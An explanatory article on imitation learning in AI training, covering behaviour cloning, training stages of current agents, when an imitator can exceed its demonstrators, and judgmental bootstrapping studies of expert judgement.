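# Imitation learning in the training of capable AI agents, and its limits

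## How an agent is trained by imitation

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of others doing it. These recordings, called demonstrations, may be games people played, routes they drove or text they wrote. Training adjusts the system until its behaviour resembles the behaviour in the recordings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces the use of imitation learning from self-driving research in 1988 through helicopter flight to robotics, video games and text generation. The paper notes that in many domains it is simple to show the desired behaviour but hard to design a formula that scores it. Imitation is the first stage in training most capable AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching the web or repairing a program.

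### A chess player made from game records

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to play chess by imitating human players. From about a billion human games played on the open server lichess.org between January and October 2023, they kept those of players below a chosen rating. Each game was a line of text in ordinary chess notation, and each network, with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers), was trained only to predict the next character. It received no rules, view of the board, rating or reward. The result of each game was included, but only as more text. To make a network play, the researchers gave it the game so far and had it write the next move. It lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

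The players whose games went into the data are collectively the source, and each of them is a demonstrator. The network is trained by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which treats imitation as supervised prediction. The network is given a situation and learns to predict what the demonstrator did next. It thereby learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

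Researchers usually call the demonstrator an "expert", and the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes behaviour cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally. The method can also be applied without that assumption, and Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy, good or bad. The demonstrator can also be a program instead of a person. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), a search algorithm puts jobs in order, and a language model learns to build similar orderings step by step.

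Language model training builds on plain behaviour cloning, but there are other kinds of imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) surveys methods for learning from recordings that show how the situation changed but not the actions taken. It also covers inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the demonstrator's goal and then trains a policy to pursue it.

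### What the training minimises

Behaviour cloning needs a number that is low when the model predicts well. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. For recorded situations $s$ and actions $a$, and a model with policy $\pi$, it is the average of

$$-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

over the data. If the model gave the recorded action a probability of 1, that action adds nothing to the loss. If the model gave it a probability near 0, it adds a great deal.

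Suppose in one common position the players choose move A in 60% of games, B in 30% and C in 10%. The loss is then $-(0.6 \ln q_A + 0.3 \ln q_B + 0.1 \ln q_C)$, where $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$ are the probabilities the model gives to each move. Four candidate models have the following losses.

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Cross-entropy loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.898 | 0 |
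| one third each | 1.099 | 0.201 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 1.262 | 0.364 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | infinite | infinite |

The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the players' frequencies. Moving a little probability from A to B raises the loss in proportion to $0.6/q_A$ and lowers it in proportion to $0.3/q_B$. At the minimum no such move can lower the loss, so the ratio of frequency to $q$ must be the same for all three actions. Since probabilities sum to one, each $q$ must then equal the corresponding frequency. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the source is a group whose members contribute equally, the minimum is the average of the members' policies.

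This calculation does not depend on how good the moves are. The ideal imitator plays A six times in ten even if A loses the queen and C wins by force.

The right-hand column of the table has a name of its own. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

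Here $p$ is the source and $q$ the model, and the divergence depends on which comes first. For the model that plays A 90% of the time, it is 0.364 with the source first and 0.241 with the model first. For the model that always plays A, it is infinite with the source first and 0.511 with the model first. The source-first version heavily penalises a model for leaving out anything the source sometimes does. The other version penalises doing what the source rarely does, and it can stay low even if the model reproduces only one of the source's habits. Ordinary behaviour cloning minimises the source-first version, so an imitator trained this way tends to cover everything in the data, including the mistakes.

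A user can still change how the finished model picks its actions by setting its temperature. The usual form raises each learned probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 1$ the example probabilities stay at 60%, 30% and 10%. At $T = 0.5$ they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at $T = 0.1$ move A gets 99.9%. At $T = 2$ they are closer together, at 47%, 33% and 19%. Zhang and colleagues use exponentials of the probabilities instead of powers, which gives different results at intermediate temperatures, but in both forms a low enough temperature makes the model always play its most probable move. They tested temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. Changing the temperature doesn't change the network's weights, so it involves no further learning.

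### Human text as a record of behaviour

A language model imitates text the way the chess network imitates games. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the source is everyone whose writing went into the training data. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) explains this correspondence and observes that most language-model training builds on imitation. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A model that matched the source's frequencies at every token would therefore also write whole essays, arguments and error messages as often as the source does.

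Systems other than language models also learn by imitation. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machine-learning systems, although few researchers described it that way. Object-recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copied translators, and transcription systems copied transcribers. His main exceptions were reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that score well, and game-playing programs that pursue an external objective. He expected that pure copying might at some point "simply stop working", and that developers would then replace or augment it. Developers have since largely augmented it.

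### The stages of training a present-day agent

Most developers disclose little about their training, but a few now publish the full sequence. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six openly released models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters.

Its training began with next-token prediction on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages. A model with only this training is called a base model. It has most of the knowledge that the finished system will have, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a similar question. Even at this stage, some of the text the model learns to imitate comes from AI. The team's pipelines, which use other AI models to write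 and rewrite documents, produced roughly 10 trillion tokens for pre-training.

The model was then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens in a stage called mid-training, which had the same objective but more carefully chosen data. This stage introduced large numbers of demonstrations of agents at work, which are long records of a model calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training of frontier models now generally includes such a stage, because ordinary pre-training data contains almost no interactions of this kind. The paper's own version uses whole code repositories, pull requests, commit histories and build logs, with a small share of agent records, so much of what the model imitates is the work of software engineers.

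Supervised fine-tuning continues training a base model on chosen example answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares the objectives of pretraining and fine-tuning, which have the same form except that the fine-tuning objective covers only the tokens of the answer, given the request. Like pretraining, fine-tuning is behaviour cloning, but its examples come from a narrower source.

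Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task instead of on demonstrations. The K2 Team trained five versions of the model, for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each version attempted the same task several times (from 8 to 128, depending on the domain), and a program or another AI model scored every attempt. Training then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided the result by the spread of the group's scores. If two of four attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the successes get a value of +1 and the failures −1. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable.

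Imitation comes first because the model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on a task it never solves. When all the attempts in a group earn the same score, the team discards the group, because comparing them provides no training signal. The first successes therefore have to come from something other than reinforcement learning.

Developers differ on what comes after that. The K2 Team merged the five versions into one model by combining their weights, and only then applied supervised fine-tuning, to repair weaknesses such as unfamiliarity with particular agent software. Fine-tuning took 8.6 of the 13.3 days spent on these last steps. NVIDIA (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, follows the more familiar order, with fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek uses both to train specialists for its V4 models, then trains a single model to reproduce what the specialists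 do. In all these recipes, pre-training, any mid-training and supervised fine-tuning are imitative, while reinforcement learning is the stage that is not.

### Which learners are purely imitative

A purely imitative learner is trained only on how well it predicts the source's behaviour, with no measure of success. The chess network meets this definition. The definition is strict because a measure of success can enter through the choice of data without changing the loss.

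Some developers copy only successful demonstrations. In the example of the three chess moves, suppose that A leads to a win 20% of the time, B 50% and C 80%. If the developer discards the lost games, A, B and C make up 34%, 43% and 23% of the moves that remain. A learner that fits these frequencies perfectly prefers B, although the players preferred A. If the learner then plays and is retrained only on the games it wins, C leads with 55% after two rounds of this. Each round is behaviour cloning with a purely imitative loss function, but the rounds together are a search for winning moves, so the learner is not purely imitative. Qin and Springenberg (2025) put this conclusion in their title, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data Is Reinforcement Learning*.

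The practice is common. For web browsing, the K2 Team had another developer's model carry out tasks on live sites, kept the 45,000 attempts that the model itself judged successful, and used them in mid-training. The proportions of web text, code and mathematics in the pre-training data also came from a comparison of predicted benchmark scores. By the strictest definition, then, hardly any commercial-scale model learns purely by imitation. But choosing a mixture is a much weaker intervention than discarding every failed attempt, so a base model is still the closest to pure imitation at that scale.

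Distillation, which trains a model to copy another AI, can teach the same behaviour as imitation from fewer examples. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn against confusing the two, and illustrate the difference with a car at a crossroads. An imitation learner sees only that the driver turned right, whereas a distilled model receives the teacher's full probabilities, say 80% right and 20% left. But a behaviour-cloned model that saw many drivers at that crossroads, 80% of whom turned right, would learn the same probabilities, because they minimise its loss. NVIDIA distilled a larger base model into Nemotron 3.5 Super over a trillion tokens, using a variant of KL divergence with the student first. It trained the smaller Lightning with the teacher first.

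A distilled model thus purely imitates its teacher, provided that nobody filters the teacher's output by success. It doesn't necessarily purely imitate people, because if the teacher went through reinforcement learning, the student also copies what the teacher learned by being rewarded for success. The student copies the teacher's oddities too. The K2 Team found that 9.2% of the examples in one batch of generated data referred to a "desired oververbosity" setting that appeared nowhere in the instructions. The team rejected them because a model trained on such examples would learn to respond to instructions that no user gave.

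The remaining case is a person who works with an AI's help. Suppose an analyst drafts reports with an AI assistant that catches her mistakes, and the record contains only the finished reports. The source is then the analyst and the assistant together. A learner that copies the reports can still be purely imitative, but it outdoes its source only if it does better than the two working together.

The K2 Team built an all-machine version of this arrangement for coding and science tasks. One model, the solver, worked on a task while an advisor with access to the reference solution and hidden tests nudged it whenever it was about to hand in flawed work. The advisor could not reveal the answer, and its private notes were left out of the record. The solver completed 54.1% of 168,990 tasks alone, and 73.0% after a second try at the failures with the advisor's help. Some of that gain may come from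 the second try itself, since the team did not rerun the failures without the advisor. Either way, the resulting demonstrations are better than the solver's unaided work. Training on them is not pure imitation, however, because the hidden tests measure success and helped shape the record.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say people are often confused about whether an imitator can outperform the expert it copies. They answer that imitators are generally not designed to do so, though they allow exceptions. An imitator may also do worse than its expert, since small errors may build up over a long task. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) mentions a self-driving car slowly drifting off the road. Developers now have other methods but still spend most of their computing power on imitation, which raises the question of what imitation is good for.

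## What it means for an imitator to exceed its source

A chess program trained on human games might play better than any of the players, or only as well but at a thousandth of the cost. People describe both as outperforming humans. Zhang and colleagues define "transcendence" exactly and use it only for playing better.

### Scoring higher than the best demonstrator

The definition starts from a reward $r(x, y)$, a number that rates the answer $y$ to the input $x$. In chess, $x$ could be the game so far, $y$ the next move, and the reward the chance of winning after that move. The learner never sees the reward. The people who evaluate it choose a set of test inputs and work out the average reward $R$ that each policy earns on them. If the demonstrators have policies $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and the trained model has policy $\hat f$, the model exceeds its source when

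$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

It has to beat the best single demonstrator on the same test. Beating the average demonstrator isn't enough.

Whether an imitator exceeds its source depends on how well it does the task, not on its speed, its cost or the number of copies running. A model that does accounts exactly as well as the accountants it imitated has not exceeded them, even if it works in seconds and a firm can run ten thousand copies. Such a model could still change the business more than one that made slightly fewer mistakes.

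Breadth is a harder case, because the result depends on the test. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. On an exam covering all three, it could beat every specialist whose writing it learned from, while losing to each of them in their own subject. A claim that a model exceeds its source therefore means little unless we know what the test covered.

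The definition also doesn't require the model to beat the demonstrators working together. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 64.8% of the time. A model that is right 62% of the time exceeds its source but is less accurate than the majority vote.

A model can also exceed its source without coming up with anything new. Zhang and colleagues warn that their chess models improved on the players by removing errors, and that this is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert. Abreu and colleagues likewise say that their framework does not capture "skill discovery".

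### Why a perfect copy scores only the average

Zhang and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 1, that in an idealised setting no imitator can exceed its source. The setting has four conditions:

- each demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given input;
- the training data cover every input in the test;
- the learner has unlimited data and fits them perfectly;
- the user samples from the finished model at temperature one.

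The proof is short. A perfect fit to the data reproduces the average of the demonstrators' policies:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

The expected reward on an input is the sum of each answer's reward times its probability. It is therefore linear in the probabilities, and averaging the policies averages their rewards:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)$$

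An average is never greater than the largest number in it, so at least one demonstrator does as well as the model or better.

Suppose Ann answers 60% of questions correctly and Ben 50%, and the training data contain equally many answers from each. The imitator in effect picks one of them at random for each question and answers as that person would. It is right $0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 55\%$ of the time, which is better than Ben and worse than Ann. Adding equally many answers from a third person who is right 40% of the time would lower its accuracy to 50%. If Ann were the only demonstrator, the imitator would match her 60%. The same holds for long answers, because $y$ can be a single word or a whole essay.

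### What happens when a condition fails

The temperature is the easiest condition to change. If Ann and Ben have the same chances on every question, the correct answer is always the most likely one, with 55% of the combined probability. A user who sets the temperature close to zero will then get it every time. Real demonstrators share some of their mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. If the other three conditions hold, Zhang and colleagues leave lowering the temperature as the only way to exceed the source.

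Abreu and colleagues instead drop the condition that each demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any input. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than doctors do. Suppose Ann is strong in law and Ben is strong in medicine, and half the test is on each subject.

| | Ann | Ben | Imitator, if both write equally on everything | Imitator, if each writes 90% of the text in their own field |
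|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 90% | 20% | 55% | 83% |
| Medicine | 30% | 80% | 55% | 75% |
| Whole test | 60% | 50% | 55% | 79% |

In the last column, the imitator exceeds both people overall without any change of temperature. With these numbers, this happens whenever each person writes more than about 58% of the text in their own field. The imitator still trails Ann on law and Ben on medicine. In general, a perfect imitator sampled at temperature one scores a weighted average of the demonstrators' scores on each input, so it can't do better on a question than the best person for that question, but it can do well across more fields than any one of them.

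Abreu and colleagues state a condition that any two demonstrators $a$ and $b$ must meet for this to work:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is the expected reward of $a$ on input $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ came from $a$. The condition requires the person who writes more about something to be better at it on the whole. In the last column of the table, law contributes $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ and medicine $(-0.5) \times (-0.8) = 0.40$, for an average of 0.48. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If Ann and Ben each wrote 52% of the text in their own field, the average would still be positive, at 0.024, but the imitator would score 56.2% and Ann would score higher.

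If the test contains inputs that never occur in training, the averaging argument no longer applies, because the loss doesn't constrain what the model does on those inputs. Its answers depend on how it generalises. One writer may know which town a woman was born in, and another which river runs through that town. A model trained on both writers' text could name the river that runs through her birthplace, although neither writer could. Unfamiliar inputs are common. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their chess data can't cover the possible positions beyond about move 15.

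Finally, real networks have limited size and data, so they never copy the demonstrator perfectly. This usually lowers their score but occasionally raises it. For example, if a demonstrator multiplies correctly except for always getting 7 × 8 wrong, a network too small to store that exception could learn the general rule and get 7 × 8 right.

No language model in use meets all four conditions, so Proposition 1 doesn't limit how well any such model can perform. It does imply that a model that exceeds its source must fail at least one condition, and anyone who claims that a model has exceeded its source should be able to say which.

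### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, makes a different argument against the idea of a human ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asks how much ability a GPT, the kind of language model OpenAI builds, would need to predict human text well.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line has the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A writer can pick 101 and 103, multiply them, and write "10403, 101, 103". A model that predicts this line from left to right gets 10403 first and has to find its factors, which is harder than multiplying. For very large primes, factoring is so hard that Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it, but the example shows that predicting a text can take an ability its writer never needed.

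He similarly argues that someone who can predict which errors you will make need not be prone to them, just as an actress can play a bad speller without being one. And people may spend hours on a text that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. This could equally be a reason to expect the model to fail.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, applies the argument to records of events. In the supplement's *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a doctor is writing a report on a patient who has become confused and developed tremors. The next word describes the ammonia in the patient's blood as either "elevated" or "normal". The doctor copies it from the laboratory result, but the model has to guess. If the word is "normal" and the model gave it a probability of 20%, its loss on that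 word is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. At 80%, the loss would be 0.22. Training therefore favours whatever inside the network predicts patients' blood tests well, even if it predicts them better than doctors can.

Another entry, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late 1500s. Brahe never worked out the laws of planetary motion. But a model trained to predict his next observation would do better the more accurately it could predict the position of Mars, including when the planet appears to move backwards.

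This doesn't contradict Proposition 1. The list of primes gives the correct factors for every product, so its writer looks like someone who can factor any number. The doctor's reports always give the right ammonia level. A perfect imitator can at best match these records. But the writer would struggle to factor an unfamiliar number, and the doctor would sometimes guess wrong without the laboratory. A model can therefore outperform the people without outperforming the records they left. The source of texts like these is largely the laboratory or the planet, and the writer only passes on the result.

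The supplement claims only that prediction is enough "in principle", and says that models did not seem to have reached that point as of early 2025. It cites studies in which models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. It also cites AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, as direct evidence that students can surpass their masters. But AlphaGo learned from games against itself as well as from human games, so it is weak evidence of what prediction alone can achieve.

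### Forecasting the results of experiments

Scientific papers are a better test because their results depend on the world, not on what the writer wants to say. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a benchmark built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each of its 200 main items pairs an original abstract with a version in which a neuroscientist has changed the result while keeping the text coherent. The task is to pick the original, so guessing would score 50%.

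The 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each item raised this only to 66.2%. The language models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the human average. A model's choice was the version to which it assigned the higher probability. Base models did better than versions trained for conversation, which suggests that the ability came from predicting text and not from later training.

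Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. Altered abstracts might also read slightly unnaturally, which a model could detect without any knowledge of neuroscience. But the models' scores fell sharply when they were given only the sentences containing the result, without the background and methods. Odd wording in those sentences therefore can't explain most of the advantage, although a subtler mismatch with the rest of the abstract might still help.

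*SciPredict* (2026) found a much smaller advantage. On its questions about the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts were better at judging which questions they could answer. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% however confident they were. On BrainBench, by contrast, both people and models were more often right when they were more confident.

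On BrainBench, a score of 20% would be far worse than guessing, so the two benchmarks test different abilities. BrainBench shows that models can tell a true result from a false one better than experts can. That doesn't mean they can predict the result of a new experiment, and on SciPredict only some of them beat the experts.

### Whether the ability shows in what a model writes

BrainBench used the models' probabilities and did not test their writing. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) shows how much skill at predicting text can differ from skill at writing it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages of web text and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a network with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who each spent around five hours making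 over 500 guesses did no better than the rest. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, but they could not tell whether unfamiliar word fragments had held people back or the filtering had introduced a bias.

GPT-2 was better than people at predicting the next token, but people wrote more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to estimate the probabilities of all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good predictor may still be poor at planning.

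Sampling from a model can also hide an ability that is visible in its probabilities. Suppose 80% of patients with the symptoms in the doctor's report have elevated ammonia, and a model has learned exactly this. Sampled at temperature one, it writes "elevated" 80% of the time regardless of the patient's true level, so it is right in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. Someone who read the probabilities and always chose the more likely word would be right in 80% of cases.

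The text that the model is continuing matters even more. After "10403" in a list of products and their factors, a perfect predictor would write 101 and 103. After "I tried to factor 10403 in my head and got", it would often write a wrong answer, because people often get this wrong. The predictor has the same ability to factor in both cases, but only the list brings it out. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that text none of the sources would ever produce counts as a prediction error in training. If so, a model that predicts better will imitate ordinary human writing more faithfully, including its mistakes. Superhuman answers should appear mainly where the record contains better answers than its writers could give on their own, as in answer keys and results sections.

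Others in the discussion doubted that models would ever predict well enough for this to matter. They argued that one can infer very little about what a real network will learn from what would minimise the loss, because the network's size and data are limited. A perfect predictor of the internet would have to break encryption keys, and nobody expects a model to do that. Some also repeated the AI researcher Yann LeCun's objection that a model generating text has to continue its own output, so one mistake, such as announcing the capture of a queen that is still on the board, can lead to more. Another commenter countered that people make such slips too and then correct them.

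Yudkowsky's post also claims that predicting text is harder than being a human, and this claim drew the most criticism. One critic replied that human brains predict too, since they try to anticipate what the senses will report, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant to compare the two tasks at their limits. He was responding to people who say that a model trained to imitate human text has no reason to become smarter than the text. The criticism does not refute his narrower claim, that such a model does have a reason, since the loss keeps falling as prediction improves past the human level. How far a network trained only on human text would get is a separate question. One reviewer of the post considered it of little practical importance by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data and reinforcement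 learning.

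## How a model of one person removes that person's inconsistency

Unlike a perfect copy, an imperfect copy of one person can score higher than that person. The oldest evidence comes from psychologists who, from the 1960s on, recorded experts' judgements, fitted a simple formula to them and found that the formula was often more accurate than the expert. Such a formula is a model of the judge. Psychologists call the practice judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics.

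### Why an expert judges the same case differently

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who uses facts such as a caller's past attempts and whether a weapon is at hand to rate how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. Given the same facts twice, he may give two different ratings because he is bored, tired, ill or distracted one of the times. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) adds headaches and the influence of recent cases to these causes. For example, a member of an admissions committee may rate an application differently after a run of strong ones.

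*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) cites a study in which bank loan officers predicted which of 60 companies would go bankrupt, and then judged ten of the companies again, some of them a week later. Their second answers matched their first 89% of the time. The files had not changed, so the other 11% of answers changed for reasons unrelated to the companies.

To build a model of the judge, a researcher writes each case as a list of numbers, called cues, and fits a weighted sum of them to the expert's judgements:

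$$\hat Y = a + b_1 X_1 + b_2 X_2 + \dots + b_k X_k$$

Here $X_1$ to $X_k$ are the cues, and the researcher chooses the constant $a$ and the weights $b_1$ to $b_k$ to minimise the average squared difference between $\hat Y$ and the expert's judgement. The fit doesn't use the true outcomes, so this is behaviour cloning with a very small model.

Suppose an admissions officer rates two applicants with identical files, giving one a 6 after a bad night's sleep and the other an 8. A formula that uses only the files must give both the same rating, and 7 minimizes the squared error. Over many files, the officer's inconsistencies cancel out if they are unrelated to the files' contents, so the formula gives the officer's usual rating for each kind of file. A perfect imitator sampled at temperature one would be as inconsistent as the officer.

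### The lens model equation

The formula also drops anything in the expert's judgement that a weighted sum can't express, and some of that may be valuable. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the two effects. It involves fitting one formula to the expert's judgements and another to the true outcomes, using the same cues for both. The expert's accuracy is then

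$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Every term is a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

- $r_a$ is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues for predicting them.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judgements and the best weighted sum of the cues for predicting those.
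- $G$ is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the outcome formula does.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge notices something true that the weighted sum misses.

The equation follows from splitting each judgement and each outcome into its formula's prediction and a remainder. If judgements and outcomes both have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have standard deviations of $R_s$ and $R_e$, and the remainders have standard deviations of $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$. Regression leaves the remainders uncorrelated with the cues. The correlation between judgement and outcome is therefore the covariance of the two predictions, $G R_e R_s$, plus the covariance of the two remainders, which is the term with $C$.

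Replacing the judge with the model removes the judge's remainder. The term with $C$ disappears, and $R_s$ becomes 1 because the model predicts its own output perfectly. The model's validity is therefore $G R_e$, and it beats the judge when

$$G R_e (1 - R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The left side is the gain from applying the judge's weights without deviation, and the right side is the loss from discarding the remainder. If $C$ is zero and the judge's weights have any validity, the model is more accurate than the judge whenever $R_s$ is below 1. If $R_s$ equals 1, the judge behaves exactly like the model, so the two are equally accurate.

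A judge who applied the same complicated rule every day would still have an $R_s$ below 1, because a weighted sum would capture only part of the rule. Many researchers call $R_s$ the judge's consistency, which is slightly misleading for this reason. The part of the judgments that the weighted sum misses is a mix of random variation and skill that the sum can't express, and $C$ indicates whether that part has any predictive value.

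### Goldberg's test on 29 psychologists

Goldberg applied the equation to data that Paul Meehl, another psychologist, had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. All had been clearly diagnosed, about half as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. Each had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gave 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience saw only these scores and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had chosen the task because it seemed poorly suited to a weighted sum. Psychologists believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern the scores formed together.

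Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings and compared both the ratings and the formula's output with the diagnoses. He did the same for a panel, whose rating of each patient was the average of all 29 individual ratings.

| | Typical psychologist | Panel of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| $R_e$ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| $R_s$ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| $C$ | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Validity of the judgements | 0.28 | 0.35 |
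| Validity of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The typical model's validity is $0.68 \times 0.46 = 0.31$. Applying the weights without deviation adds $0.31 \times 0.23 = 0.07$ to validity, and discarding the remainder subtracts $0.08 \times 0.89 \times 0.64$, or a little under 0.05. The net gain is close to the 0.028 that Goldberg measured. If $C$ had been about 0.13 instead of 0.08, the typical psychologist would have matched the model's validity.

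The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases, and where it was less accurate the difference was tiny. The improvement was modest. The best psychologist reached 0.39 and the best model 0.43, while a formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves, which is not imitation, reached 0.46. Results varied more between the groups of patients. In one group of 181, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the typical model only 0.13. This group also had the highest $C$, at 0.19.

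A model did not improve on the panel. Steadier weights added only $0.33 \times 0.11 = 0.04$ to accuracy, while discarding the remainder subtracted 0.05. Averaging 29 ratings had already cancelled most of the random variation, as the rise in $R_s$ from 0.77 to 0.89 indicates. The formula therefore had little noise left to remove, but it still discarded whatever the psychologists jointly saw in the patterns of scores. This supports the view that the individual models did better because they removed noise. Averaging worked better than modelling here, but it requires every psychologist to judge every patient. It also evens out differences between people, an effect that neural networks trained on many people can reproduce.

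A formula with 11 weights can fit some of the random error in a small set of ratings and carry it over to new patients. To test for this, Goldberg fitted the formulas to some of the patients and compared their accuracy with the psychologists' on the rest. Formulas fitted to half the patients were more accurate than the psychologists in 86% of the comparisons. The figure was 79% for formulas fitted to a seventh of the patients (123) and 72% for those fitted to a tenth (86). He repeated the test on the 200 patients from one setting, where the psychologists were most accurate. Every formula fitted to all 200 was more accurate than the psychologist it modeled. Formulas fitted to only 33 and tested on the others were more accurate in 62% of the comparisons.

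### How large the gain is in other studies

In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) concluded that a model of the judge will improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He thought people could use such a model "blindly" where they had no record of outcomes. Two later reviews covering many more studies found that these models improve judgements on average, but not on every task.

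*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results on 259 tasks from 78 papers. The judges' average validity was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64. The models' advantage was 0.11 for novices but 0.01 for experts. The equation helps explain the difference, since $C$ averaged 0.17 in the tasks with experts and 0.03 in those with novices. Experts apparently used more information that the formulas couldn't capture. The advantage also fell from 0.10 to 0.05 when judges had to work out the cues instead of receiving them as numbers.

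These averages may make the models look better than they are. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, many with only two or three cues. Where a paper didn't report $C$, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero, which rules out any loss from using the formula. They considered this reasonable given how the experimenters had constructed the data, but the assumption isn't guaranteed to hold in real cases.

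*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) kept closer to real decisions and left out studies that gave judges feedback. Across 52 tasks and 1,110 models, the average gain was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. The paper reports that the models did better in 42 of the 52 tasks, but its list of results has 35 gains, 11 losses and 6 differences that round to zero, so the 42 must include some near-ties.

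The largest losses, between 0.14 and 0.19, came from a study in which clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests. Models also did worse than managers at predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed (by 0.08) and worse than polygraph examiners at detecting lies (by 0.06). Models and people tied on four weather-forecasting tasks. Camerer's advice is sound on average, but 11 losses in 52 are too many to follow it blindly on a particular task.

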